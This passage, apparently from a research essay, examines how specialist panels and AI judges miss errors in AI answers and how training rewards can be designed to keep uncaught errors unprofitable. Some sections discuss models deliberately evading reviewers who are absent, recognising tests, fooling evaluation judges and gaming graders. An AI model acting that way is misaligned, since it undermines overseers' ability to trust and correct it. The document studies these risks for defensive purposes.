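The researchers could check what the model knows by asking about each part of the answer separately, with no panel in the prompt. If the model reliably gives the right thyroid dose when asked separately but the wrong one when no endocrinologist will review the plan, ignorance can't explain the error. Carelessness still might, because a model could put less effort into a part that nobody will check. Signs in its reasoning or internal activity that it knew the dose was wrong when it wrote the plan would be stronger evidence that the error was deliberate. Without such signs, a habit that generalizes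 to every new panel would also be hard to tell from a deliberate strategy.

Mentioning a nephrologist may also make the model more likely to consider the kidneys, which would reduce kidney errors even if the model were not trying to evade review. As a control, another version of the prompt could mention a nephrologist who referred the patient but will not review the plan. If kidney errors fall just as much with that version, the mention alone explains the drop.

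If no endocrinologist is on the panel, the model might also conclude that the user doesn't care about hormones. Højmark and colleagues had a similar problem in early experiments, when models took one party's preference as a clue to what others wanted. They solved it by giving the other party the opposite preference. In the panel test, the prompt could state that the patient needs every part of the plan to be right, whoever reviews it.

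The test would need a fairly large set of questions. If the error rate in a field were 5% with a specialist and 10% without one, researchers would need about 430 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the error rate without a specialist were only 7.5%, they would need nearly 1,500 in each.

The most serious difficulty is that the model may realize it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that some models treated a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a trap and sided with the user. A model that did the same here would show no shift, even if it would exploit a real panel. The problem seems to be growing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than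 any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

Researchers could reduce this problem by teaching the model about the panel through fine-tuning, the method Højmark and colleagues used, instead of naming the reviewers in the prompt. One copy would learn that panels of this kind never include an endocrinologist, another that they never include a nephrologist, and both would then answer identical prompts. But fine-tuned models did not always recall the beliefs they had been taught when they worked on a task, so researchers who found no shift would have to check that the model had remembered who was on the panel. Nobody appears to have run either the prompted or the fine-tuned version with a panel of specialists.

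## Would more experts or AI judges close the gaps?

An organizer who notices that nobody on the panel knows about hormones can recruit an endocrinologist, who will veto wrong thyroid doses. This works whenever the organizer can name the missing field, although every new member also adds some false vetoes. Interface errors are harder to deal with, because someone on the panel has to know how one field's choices affect another's.

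### How many combinations need a reviewer?

Twenty fields form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 groups of three. The imaginary panel with one doctor from each of the 127 US specialties and subspecialties has 8,001 pairs and 333,375 groups of three. Nobody could recruit a separate expert for each combination, but one person can know several fields. A reviewer who knows five fields covers 10 pairs, so covering every pair among 20 fields takes at least 19 such reviewers, and 21 are enough if the organizer chooses their fields well. Each reviewer also covers 10 groups of three, so covering all 1,140 takes at least 114 reviewers. The number of reviewers needed therefore depends heavily on whether errors usually involve two fields or more than two.

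Software testers have a similar problem. A program with 20 settings and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must hold at once for a program to fail. For example, two conditions must hold if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes.

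The failures in these studies required only a few conditions to occur together. In 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six. The 329 error reports that Kuhn and colleagues analyzed from a large NASA data system fit the same pattern.

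This greatly reduces the number of tests needed, because a single test of a program with 20 settings tries 190 pairs at once. About 180 tests can cover every pair of values in the example above, and about 20,000 can cover every group of four. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, reports that in several later studies, covering groups of four to six caught every fault that exhaustive testing did, though this is not guaranteed.

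If errors in AI answers follow the same pattern, reviewers who understand pairs of fields would catch most interface errors. But Kuhn and colleagues counted settings, not fields of knowledge. One expert may be enough to catch a failure that depends on four settings if all four concern the heart, while a single unusual dose may be wrong for reasons that span several fields. A tester can compare the program's output with the right one, but a panel has to recognize the error without an answer key. The medical figure also leaves out 233 recalls because their records had too little detail, and these may include some of the more complicated failures.

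Testing all pairs of inputs also did worse in one of the areas most relevant to a panel. In planning software for a NASA spacecraft, it found only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interfaces, compared with over 80% of the bugs that produced wrong plans or kept the software from finding one.

Reviewers who each check a pair of parts can all miss small departures that add up. In the earlier design with five parts, each part had a 4% chance of failing, and the client could accept a 10% chance of failure overall. Any two parts have a 7.8% chance of at least one failure, so someone who reviews only those two has no reason to object. Any three have an 11.5% chance, which exceeds the client's limit.

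### Second opinions that fail together

Adding a second specialist in a field the panel already covers can reduce the number of errors missed in that field, but only if the two specialists miss different errors. Suppose each of two cardiologists overlooks 20% of the cardiac errors they could detect. If their misses are independent, both will overlook 4% of those errors, but if they miss exactly the same ones, both will still overlook 20%.

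Programmers have tested this kind of independence directly. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output, in the hope that their mistakes will rarely coincide. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on one million more.

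The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

Knight and Leveson calculated how many joint failures to expect by chance from each program's own failure rate. If the programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. This comes to about 127 tests in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), so the actual number of joint failures was ten times higher.

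The programmers made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed occurred in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

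Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one small program, and had originally concluded that the method might still work but would be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent such joint failures.

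Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, model and programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

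Voting still helped a lot. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419. Voting removed the unusual mistakes of one very bad program, but not the mistakes that most of a group shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems with 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Mixing models therefore helps, but far less than it would if they failed independently.

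### What can a generalist AI judge add?

A large language model has some knowledge of every field on a medical panel, so a single AI judge can read a whole treatment plan and notice that two doses that are each acceptable alone are dangerous together. An organizer could also have it consider each of the 190 pairs of fields, and even the 1,140 groups of three, a task that would exhaust a person.

Those questions would produce many false alarms. If the judge wrongly objects to 1% of harmless pairs, and these mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false objection to 85% of right answers (1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰). The organizer would need someone to assess each objection instead of counting it as a veto.

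AI judges can also check an answer step by step. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that rewrites a solution as a series of states. Each step from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. AI judges then check whether the justification accounts for everything that changed. An unstated assumption is harder to miss this way, because it should appear as a change without a justification. The system certifies the answer if every step passes and otherwise declines.

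One study compared Theoria with two AI judges that read each solution as a whole and gave it a confidence score. Each method certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, mostly in mathematics, and 91% to 93% of the certified answers matched the answer key. At least one method made an error on 15 questions, and on 13 of these (87%) at least one other method avoided it.

This figure makes the methods seem more independent than they were. The AI system that produced the solutions got 30 questions wrong, and the methods could make errors almost only on those. Each method made seven or eight errors, so if the errors had been spread randomly over the 30 questions, any two methods would have shared about two. Theoria shared two with one of the general judges and four with the other, and the two general judges also shared four. The numbers are too small to say much about which methods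 are more alike.

An organizer also doesn't know in advance which method is right. Requiring all three to certify an answer raised the accuracy of certified answers to 97% but left 118 of the 185 questions uncertified. Two certified answers still disagreed with the answer key, but they may not be wrong, because a separate panel of four AI judges found both disputes ambiguous.

A test with planted errors gives better evidence that how a proof is checked matters. Saldivar and Slivinski generated 95 flawed proofs in 15 fields and had the same model review them in two ways. It caught 90 when checking step by step and 79 when reading the whole proof. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where step-by-step checking caught 29 of 32 and whole-proof reading caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic mistakes, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems.

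But checking individual steps has a weakness like a specialist panel's. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that a term's meaning can drift over several steps that each look acceptable, and that a judge of individual steps can miss errors that can only be detected with the whole context. A reader of the whole answer may catch these, which is a good reason to use both kinds of check. Nobody has yet tested Theoria against a model trained to fool its judges.

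### AI judges share mistakes with each other and with the model they judge

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement above chance is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that chooses the same wrong option as the model it reviews is of little use for catching that error.

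More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models from the same company also tended to make similar mistakes. The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Shared mistakes make AI judges too generous. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

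Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when AI judges graded free-form answers without an answer key. They measured how much more similar two models' answers were than chance would produce, given the models' accuracy. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have improved.

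This is a particular problem in training. A policy already tends to make certain mistakes, and a similar judge is especially likely to accept them, so these mistakes have high exposure from the start. The human specialists on a panel may have gaps too, but those gaps didn't come from the same training data as the policy's mistakes.

### How many votes do nine AI judges provide?

Adding more AI judges would solve the problem if their opinions were independent, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that they were far from independent. The study tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as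 correct.

Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. A correlation of 1 means both judges err on exactly the same items, and 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict the other's. The average across pairs was 0.391.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as that of the real panel. Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of a single judge's error by k. If their errors have an average correlation φ, the variance is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ, so

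effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. With 100 judges and the same average correlation, it would be only 2.5, and no number of judges could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

If the same correlation held for the two cardiologists who each overlook 20% of errors, both would overlook an error with probability 0.2² + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. That is well above the 4% for independent misses, but half the rate of one cardiologist alone.

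Kohli also estimated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently:

| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
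| Which of two AI answers is better | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel, though an organizer without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Reasoning step by step made the judges' errors slightly more alike, and more sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies.

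These are all classification tasks, and some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous enough that the judges' "wrong" answers may have been defensible. The models are also fairly old. Newer models may be more accurate, but Kim and Goel's results give little reason to expect the newer models' errors to be more independent.

A majority vote is also a poor model of a veto panel, where one objection stops an answer. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict was wrong on 28% of the 1,000 items. The nine judges all agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, far more than the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges. Requiring everyone to agree removed many errors, but it left 681 items unresolved, and the majority had been right on 63% of them.

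Other studies support using a few different judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt labeled products for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. An organizer who tells one model to act as a cardiologist and then as a nephrologist may therefore get less review than two specialists would provide.

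*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares every panel of five or seven judges from the same pool. On all four datasets, some panels were more accurate than the panel of the individually best judges, and at least 98.5% of those more accurate panels also had more effective votes. A slightly weaker judge can be the better addition if it makes different mistakes. But finding such a judge requires questions with known answers, ideally including the cross-field errors the organizer is worried about.

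### Someone responsible for the whole answer

Engineers and doctors often rely on someone responsible for how the parts fit together. A systems engineer doesn't have to design the engine or the radio but tracks how each affects the other. A general physician can do something similar for a patient with several specialists. On a panel, such an integrator could also compare the answer with the original question and look for omissions outside every specialist's field. Adding specialists would leave both of these tasks undone.

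An integrator needs estimates from the specialists as well as vetoes. In the earlier prescription example, the blood-pressure drug would lower the patient's kidney function by 16 points and the painkiller would lower it by 18, while the patient could safely lose 30. If the cardiologist and the rheumatologist each report their own drug's effect on the kidneys, the integrator only has to add two numbers. The five engineers' risk estimates would likewise let the integrator calculate the risk for the whole design without knowing how any of the parts work. Choosing what to ask for is the hard part, because an effect that nobody thinks to report will stay hidden.

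The integrator could instead set a limit for each part in advance. If the whole design may have at most a 10% chance of failure, each of the five parts can have at most about 2.1%. This is simpler, but it rejects an acceptable design in which one part has a 5% risk and the other four have almost none. Separate limits for the two drugs had the same problem.

The evidence for integrators is mostly indirect. The general practitioner and two pharmacists in the study by Dumbreck and colleagues found hundreds of potentially serious drug interactions that the guidelines rarely mentioned. They searched systematically with a reference book, so we can't tell how many a physician would notice during an ordinary appointment. An integrator also needs the authority to act on a concern. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators saw signs of the thruster error but never reported them formally.

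An AI judge could list possible conflicts between fields, and a human integrator could decide which ones matter. Wu and colleagues divided the work similarly to build their lists of medical actions, but they didn't test whether physicians and AI together catch more errors in a finished plan than either does alone.

People may at least make different mistakes from AI judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the first three tasks in the table, about twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew labels at random from the pool of 100 annotators, so the estimate ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The tasks also required only ordinary reading. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of humans and models would be more independent.

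Mixed panels could lose some of that independence if the human relies on the AI. Hayati and colleagues found that the researchers they followed valued ChatGPT's output most outside their primary field, which is where an integrator mostly works. As a precaution, the integrator could write down their own concerns before seeing the AI's list. The organizer can then see which errors each found independently and use the overlap to estimate how many both missed.

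## How can uncaught errors be counted and made unprofitable?

When two reviewers search for errors separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists count animals this way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark a first batch, release it, and later catch a second. If a third of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a third of the population. In software inspection, several people read a document or program to look for faults. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's arrival in that field to 1992. Inspectors miss many faults, and *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites an average of only 57% found.

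Suppose two reviewers find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so presumably finds about half of all errors, and those 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain undetected.

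The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If both reviewers find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, they overlap a lot and the estimate is too low. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of the formula on NASA software professionals' inspections of documents with known faults. The estimates tended to be too low and were inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. AI judges that share blind spots would cause the same underestimate.

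The formula fails when specialists work in strictly separate fields. If a cardiologist finds 20 errors about the heart and a nephrologist finds 15 about the kidneys, no error is found by both, so m is zero and the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction, which worked best for two inspectors in El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulations, adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 21 × 16 / 1 − 1, or 335 errors, even if the two specialists have found all 35 that exist. Without overlap, the counts contain no information about what both missed. Briand and colleagues note that even the most general model they tested does not cover inspectors who concentrate on particular types of fault.

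An organizer can avoid this by hiring two cardiologists and two nephrologists and making a separate estimate for each field. But these estimates cover only missed errors within each field. Suppose the two reviewers in the first example also read 12 wrong thyroid doses that neither can recognize. Their counts are still 20, 15 and 10, so the estimate is still 30, although the true total is now 42. More overlap between reviewers doesn't help count errors that none of them can detect.

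### Planting errors on purpose

An organizer who suspects a gap can insert known errors into good answers and count how many the panel vetoes. Briand and colleagues trace this idea in software to Mills, who proposed it in 1972. If a panel vetoes 8 of 20 planted errors of one type, it catches about 40% of such errors. If it also vetoes 6 real errors of that type, there were probably about 15 in total, so about 9 got through.

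If the panel vetoes none of 20 planted thyroid errors, its true catch rate is below 14% with 95% confidence, so the organizer has found a gap or something close to one. The organizer still doesn't know how many real thyroid errors there are, because scaling up the number caught to an estimated total requires at least one catch.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same limit after planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence. Litvak considered using the catch rates to estimate how common each type of error is in real papers, but noted that this fails for types that no system catches.

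The organizer should also include answers without planted errors, to count false vetoes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did this with 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning, into which they inserted 357 errors at three levels of severity. One of the reviewers they tested, Skepthical, resembles a panel because it has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general problems. In astrophysics it caught 70.6% of the errors, while the best single model given similar instructions caught 61.3%. In machine learning it caught 76.7% and that model caught 81.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage was clearest on citation errors in astrophysics, because it always retrieved and read the cited papers. It caught 46.7% of those errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7%.

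Planted errors are only useful if they resemble real ones, and they are often too easy to find. Litvak's first set was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studied a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers with low confidence scores. Checks by an AI judge led the system to withhold 70% to 90% of planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of real ones. It also withheld more than a third of correct answers. Planted errors can also be too hard to find. According to *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), earlier research found that faults planted by hand could make software tests look worse than they were.

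Many planted errors change only one place, whereas real ones often involve several. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies in which more than 50% and more than 70% of real software faults involved more than two locations. The paper recommends combining several small changes, which is also a good way to plant an interface error. In the earlier example of two drugs that both affect the kidneys, the organizer could start from a safe plan with 6 units of each. Raising only the blood-pressure drug to 8 units or only the painkiller to 9 is still safe, but doing both is not.

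Someone who understands both drugs has to confirm that the result is wrong. This takes care even in simpler cases. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) inspected 40 of its planted errors and judged only 33 valid. Planted errors can therefore test for any type of uncaught error that the organizer can think of and verify, but no others. No published study seems to have planted cross-field errors to test a panel of separate specialists.

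### Waiting for the truth

Later evidence can show whether some answers were right without anyone on the panel having to judge them. For example, a biopsy may settle a diagnosis. The organizer can take a random sample of answers that passed review, wait for the outcomes, and count the errors the review missed. This can catch types of error that nobody predicted.

Suppose none of 300 such answers is an escaping error. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the organizer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. With three escaping errors among the 300, the upper limit would be about 2.6%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the organizer would need about 3,000 answers with no escaping errors.

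The bound holds only for the questions and the policy sampled. Diagnoses that resolve quickly may be easier than the rest, and passing answers are wrong more often on hard questions. Some errors also don't show up in outcomes, as when a patient recovers even though the answer omitted follow-up advice. An audit can go out of date as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker with no answer key that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

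Training records cannot replace slow audits for finding wrong answers that a grader accepts if the records contain no evidence of correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A grader could accept exactly the same answers in two worlds, one where all of them are right and another where some are wrong. The rewards, and therefore the training, would be identical, so a monitor that sees only the records must raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on these records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking the loss of right answers.

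Moya and colleagues then audit some accepted answers for correctness and use the results to correct the training updates. In their experiment with a language model, rewards had been rising while correctness fell. With the correction, accepted errors declined and correctness rose, even though they audited only some of the answers. They did not test a panel, or audits whose results arrive months later, after the model has changed.

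Audits could also make escaping errors unprofitable through a fine. In an earlier example, false vetoes reduced the average reward for a right answer to 0.9, while an escaping error earned 1. If the organizer audits a random 2% of passing answers and deducts a fine L from the reward for each wrong one, an escaping error earns 1 − 0.02L on average, which is less than a right answer earns when L is above 5.

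Standard group-relative training would weaken the fine because it divides scores by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight answers receive a reward of 1 and the eighth is fined, the eighth's normalized score is −2.65 however large the fine is. The organizer would have to audit more answers or leave out the division.

### Paying only for what someone has checked

Changing how the panel replies could reduce the reward for uncaught errors without waiting to learn the correct answer. Yin and colleagues let a specialist answer only yes or no. Specialists could instead mark each part of an answer as "wrong", "checked and sound" or "outside my field". The answer would earn a reward only if no part is marked "wrong" and each part is marked "checked and sound" by at least one specialist.

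Take a panel with a reliable cardiologist and nobody who knows about hormones. The AI sees three equally common kinds of patient:

| Patient | Chance of the likeliest heart disease | Chance of the likeliest hormonal disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probably heart disease | 70% | 20% |
| Probably hormonal disease | 5% | 90% |
| Unclear | 25% | 15% |

If an answer earns 1 unless someone vetoes it, the hormonal diagnosis earns 1 for every patient, so a fully optimized AI always gives it. If unchecked answers earn nothing, the AI always names the heart disease, since even a 5% chance of a reward is better than none. A third rule adds a reward of 0.3 for referring the patient to a specialist outside the panel. The AI then names the heart disease only when the patient has more than a 30% chance of having it.

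| Rule | Right | Wrong but vetoed | Wrong and not vetoed | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward unless vetoed | 42% | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| No reward if unchecked | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| No reward if unchecked, 0.3 for a referral | 23% | 10% | 0% | 67% |

The second and third rules eliminate uncaught errors, but they also make the AI stop giving the hormonal diagnosis to patients for whom it would be right 90% of the time. Under the third rule, the AI refers two thirds of all patients. Lowering the reward for a referral to 0.2 would make it attempt the unclear cases too, which would raise right answers to 32% and vetoed answers to 35%.

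The AI may also give less ambitious answers. If nobody can check a thyroid dose, the simplest way to earn the reward is to leave the dose out of the plan. Nobody marks a missing part, so the rule could make omissions more common. Interface errors still pass, because the cardiologist and the rheumatologist can each honestly mark their own drug's dose as sound. The organizer could list the combination as a separate part that someone must check, but only after realizing that it matters. Small departures that add up and answers to the wrong question pass for the same reason.

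The rule therefore mainly helps in fields without a specialist. The best evidence for it comes from Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026). They trained models on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts, where a program can check a proof of either answer. They measured honesty as how often a model correctly answered that a statement did not follow, out of the cases where it didn't. When only answers with a valid proof earned a reward, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest.

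The results were very different when "it follows" also earned a reward b without a proof. Suppose an honest answer earns r if its proof is valid, which happens with probability p. Honesty should survive if pr exceeds b, the same comparison as between a diagnosis and a referral. No run above this threshold ended in collapse, but most runs well below it did. In one setting with pr at 92% of b, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps.

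The threshold also limits how much an organizer can reward referrals. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a reward for "I don't know" on grade-school mathematics, with a model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. If a right answer earns 1, a reward above roughly 0.7 for "I don't know" risks teaching such a model to stop answering. Rewarding checkable answers too much is also risky. In a programming version, which rewarded proofs that a program had a bug, raising pr to three times b made two models call about half of all correct programs buggy. A medical model might likewise start diagnosing heart disease in patients who don't have it.

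Two reward designs offer ways to tune when a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know". If that amount is zero, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model earns 0.3 for declining a question that has no answer and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what information is missing. An organizer could give a larger reward for a referral if it names the right kind of specialist.

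Rewarding an answer only if every part has been checked could leave most good answers unrewarded. If answers have 20 parts, each with an independent 95% chance of having been checked, only 36% of answers qualify. Venkat and Anjali found a similar problem. Part of their original score dropped to zero for any unsupported claim, even in a side comment, and on one benchmark their system withheld 49.0% of correct answers. Under a new rule based mainly on whether repeated attempts agreed, it withheld 8.8%. The requirement should probably apply only to the parts that could make an answer harmful.

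Nobody has tested three replies with a panel of specialists, and much depends on whether specialists use them honestly. A busy cardiologist may mark a hormonal claim as sound because it looks familiar, and the claim then earns the reward as if someone had checked it.

### Keeping specialists out of training

A developer could also train a model with a cardiologist and a nephrologist judging its answers, and let an endocrinologist see the answers only during evaluation. The endocrinologist can then notice if errors in their field, such as wrong thyroid doses, become more common during training. The developer could withhold an integrator in the same way, who would judge how the parts of an answer fit together and look for interface errors, omissions and answers to the wrong question. The drawback is that withholding experts leaves an avoidable gap in the training panel.

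The evidence so far comes from AI graders and is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that an AI auditor given no information about a training judge's biases flagged all six runs in which a model had exploited them. In another study they describe, models trained against judges that reason step by step also learned to fool the separate judge used for evaluation. These models won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A grader withheld from training may therefore share the weaknesses of the graders used in training. It also stops being independent if developers test many versions of a model and keep the one it scores highest.

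### Changing the panel

Rotation uses the endocrinologist's knowledge during training without requiring them to review every answer. Suppose the endocrinologist joins a random one in five reviews and always catches wrong thyroid doses. These errors then earn 0.8 on average, while a right answer that specialists wrongly veto 10% of the time earns 0.9. With the earlier penalty weight of 0.02, the ratio of right answers to these errors would rise by a factor of about 148 instead of falling by that factor.

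This comparison assumes that the model can find the right answer. If the model has learned that the endocrinologist joins one review in five, it will assign an 80% probability to the endocrinologist being absent. In the earlier calculation about deliberate evasion, the probability needed was 84% on an easy question and 15% on a hard one. Rotation would therefore narrowly deter evasion on the easy question but do little on the hard one, where the endocrinologist would have to join more than 85% of reviews. Rotation also requires that the model have no advance information about who will review a particular answer.

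Rotation works only for errors that someone in the wider pool can detect, so it covers missing fields and, if the pool includes integrators, some interface errors and omissions. Nobody has tried rotating specialists. The closest experiments used random rubric dropout and an occasional perfect checker, and their results were only somewhat encouraging.

### Stopping before the errors take over

A limit on how hard training optimizes the reward affects every type of escaping error, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize the error. In the earlier example with false vetoes, accuracy collapsed only when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was very weak. A developer can therefore keep the penalty strong or stop training early.

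Moya and colleagues explain why waiting can be costly. They assume that the grader never rejects a right answer and that training has no penalty. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, let g_R, g_E and g_V be the directions in which changing the model's parameters raises the (log) probability of that kind of answer fastest. Then q grows when

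(g_E − g_R) · (g_R − g_V) + q‖g_E − g_R‖² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over right answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so growth in q can reinforce itself. For the simple policy described earlier, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the share of accepted errors grows once they make up more than half of what passes.

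Limiting optimization keeps uncaught errors near their original rate, but it doesn't remove the ones the model already makes, and it slows the learning of right answers. Moya and colleagues prove that a penalty based only on the policy and the grader's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing right answers. The rubric experiments showed that finding the best point to stop optimizing requires a better judge than the training grader.

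Finding it for a panel would require audits or withheld specialists, and a fairly large sample. In the example with false vetoes, lowering the penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces accuracy from 90% to 85%. The developer would need about 690 answers of known correctness at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level.
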